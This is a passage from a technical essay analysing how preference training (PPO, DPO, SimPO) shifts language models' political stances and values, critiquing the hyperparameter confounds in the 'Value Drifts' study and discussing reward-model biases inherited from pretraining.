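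The paper's text also understates the effect of DPO with reversed labels, saying that DPO moved only partway toward a stance that was rare after SFT and did not make it dominant. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 90 points in Llama 3B from WildChat, which began with at least 86% neutral answers. Averaged over the 11 topics, DPO moved this model 42 points toward support under normal labels and 49 points toward opposition under reversed ones. Only Qwen fits the paper's description, moving 44 points toward support under normal labels and 23 toward opposition under reversed ones. The text also says that Llama's support on immigration changed by 46 points under reversed labels, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 46 points and support fell by 6.

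### Whether the algorithms had equal conditions

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so a 50-point gap between them needs explaining. PPO, DPO and SimPO all ran for three passes over the data with a batch size of 32, or about 890 updates. But DPO's learning rate was 0.00001, while the other two used 0.0000005. With the Adam optimizer, step size depends mostly on the learning rate, so DPO could move the weights about 20 times as far per update.

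The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO used the same learning rate as PPO and still moved further from the WildChat starting point. PPO may also have had too little training. It raised support for climate action by 5 points on the synthetic pairs and by 20 on UltraFeedback, which has more than six times as many pairs.

The values of β also differed, with a KL weight of 0.05 for PPO and a β of 0.1 for DPO. If both had fitted the same scores and reached their optima, PPO would have moved twice as far from the reference in log-odds, which makes the result more surprising.

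Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept PPO close to the SFT model. But DPO's objective contains the same penalty with twice the weight, so the penalty alone can't explain the gap between the two. At PPO's weight of 0.05, a stance that scores only 0.2 higher than the alternatives has its odds multiplied by 55 at the optimum, which would take it from 5% of answers to 74%. Since PPO barely moved, either it stopped far short of its optimum or its reward model gave the answers nearly equal scores.

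The study doesn't report how accurately the reward models ranked the two stances. The reward models trained for one pass over the pairs, with the same learning rate as DPO. In the Alpaca runs with reversed labels, the reward model must have learned to favor opposition somewhat, or PPO would not have moved so far in that direction.

Neutral answers may explain why PPO shifted the models fine-tuned on Alpaca but not those fine-tuned on WildChat. The synthetic responses were written to take sides, so few of the preference pairs show whether a neutral answer is better or worse than a supportive one. After SFT on WildChat, the models mostly gave neutral answers. PPO would therefore have sampled few supportive or opposing answers, and its reward model would have had little basis for scoring the neutral ones. Models trained on Alpaca take sides more often, which gives PPO answers that the reward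 model can distinguish. DPO avoids the problem because it trains directly on the pairs.

Nobody compared neutral answers either, so DPO's loss barely constrains them. On abortion, DPO nearly eliminated neutral answers from Llama 3B under either set of labels, although little in the comparisons favored removing them. PPO and DPO could both have fitted the pairs well and still ended with very different shares of neutral answers.

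The experiment is therefore strong evidence that stances can change after SFT, and that PPO and DPO can give different results on the same pairs. It is weaker evidence that the algorithms themselves cause the difference, because learning rates, β and coverage could produce much of it. Repeating the experiment with equal tuning, a measured reward model and some neutral responses in the pairs would show how much of the difference remains.

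### An effect of β that contradicts the formula

According to the formula for π*, a smaller β allows a policy to move further from the reference. Consistent with this, Bhatia and colleagues found that a smaller KL weight gave larger changes in stance with PPO. But they report that a smaller β gave smaller changes with DPO, which they attribute to the model staying closer to the reference.

This couldn't have happened if DPO had been near an optimum with finite scores, because halving β doubles the log-ratio gap needed to fit the same preferences. In the synthetic labels, however, the chosen stance wins every comparison, so β affects how fast the policy moves but not where it would eventually stop.

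Learning speed depends on β in two ways. The loss scales the update for a pair by β · σ(−βm), where m is the pair's log-ratio gap. At the start m is zero, so the factor is 0.05 when β is 0.1 but only 0.005 when β is 0.01. As the gap grows, the factor shrinks faster with the larger β, and once m passes about 31, the smaller β gives larger updates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a larger β strengthens updates while the policy separates a pair worse than the reference does, and tends to weaken them once the policy does better. A short run may therefore show only the early phase, when a smaller β means slower learning.

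*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback with several values of β. When β was one millionth or less, the loss stayed near log 2, its value before training, and the KL divergence stayed near zero. When β was one thousandth, the model clearly learned. According to the formula, the smallest values of β should have moved the policy furthest from the reference, but they left it close to the reference.

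It is uncertain whether the same mechanism explains the result in *Value Drifts*. Adam should cancel much of β's effect on the size of each step unless β is tiny. But *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, which also used Adam, reports that the effect of β can change direction within the range people use. Whatever the mechanism, an effect with the wrong sign is good evidence that the length and speed of training determined how far DPO moved. The best β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO, 0.003, also supports this conclusion.

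### Studies that also vary the base model

Bhatia and colleagues used two model families, Llama and Qwen, but these differ in much more than their pretraining text, and the study focuses on what happens after pretraining. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the base model, the feedback dataset and the alignment method. It used a cognitive science model of polite speech, which describes how a speaker weighs competing goals when choosing what to say. Values shifted most in early training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or alignment method.

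This resembles the pretraining column of the invented example. But a small effect of the feedback dataset is informative only if the datasets favor different behavior. Two datasets that both reward helpful, polite answers may produce similar models even when the preferences matter a lot, a possibility that reversing the labels rules out.

The base model can also affect the reward itself. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models built from Llama or Gemma score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships. Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The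 Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and the pretrained models they were built from, so it existed before any post-training. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, with identical settings and data. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed only during the first third of training. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. The source of the pairs mattered much less than their number. In a test with Qwen, a difference remained even after 100,000 pairs.

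If both reward models had learned people's true scores, the base model would have had no effect on them. The gap is therefore another sign that training fell short of its ideal result, and it shrinks with more data, which fits that explanation. The gap also complicates the test of changing the base model under RLHF, because a new base model can change both π_ref and r. A developer could separate the two effects by keeping the same reward model across base models. The study measured only one-word answers and reward scores, so it doesn't show how much policies trained with these reward models would differ.

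Preference data can also override a base model's biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often a model favors one prefix over another when the response stays the same. Different base models had different biases before preference training, but the reward models converged on similar ones afterward, so the paper attributes those biases mainly to the training. This needn't conflict with Christian and colleagues' result, because the preference pairs may contain a strong signal about the prefixes and only a weak one about whether love is greater than freedom.

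Preference training also changed values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*, reports significant changes in both stages and much smaller ones during reinforcement learning. The researchers could partly predict DPO's changes without training, using the model's activations on the preference pairs (Spearman correlation 0.74). This suggests that the direction of the change depended on the content of the pairs, not just on the additional training.

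The change may be narrower than it appears. According to a summary by MATS, a research training program, most of it came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests. A model that refuses less will seem to value safety less on many questions, even if its values have not otherwise changed. But refusal matters for safety, and in this model DPO on a developer's own preference data changed the refusal behavior that SFT had set.
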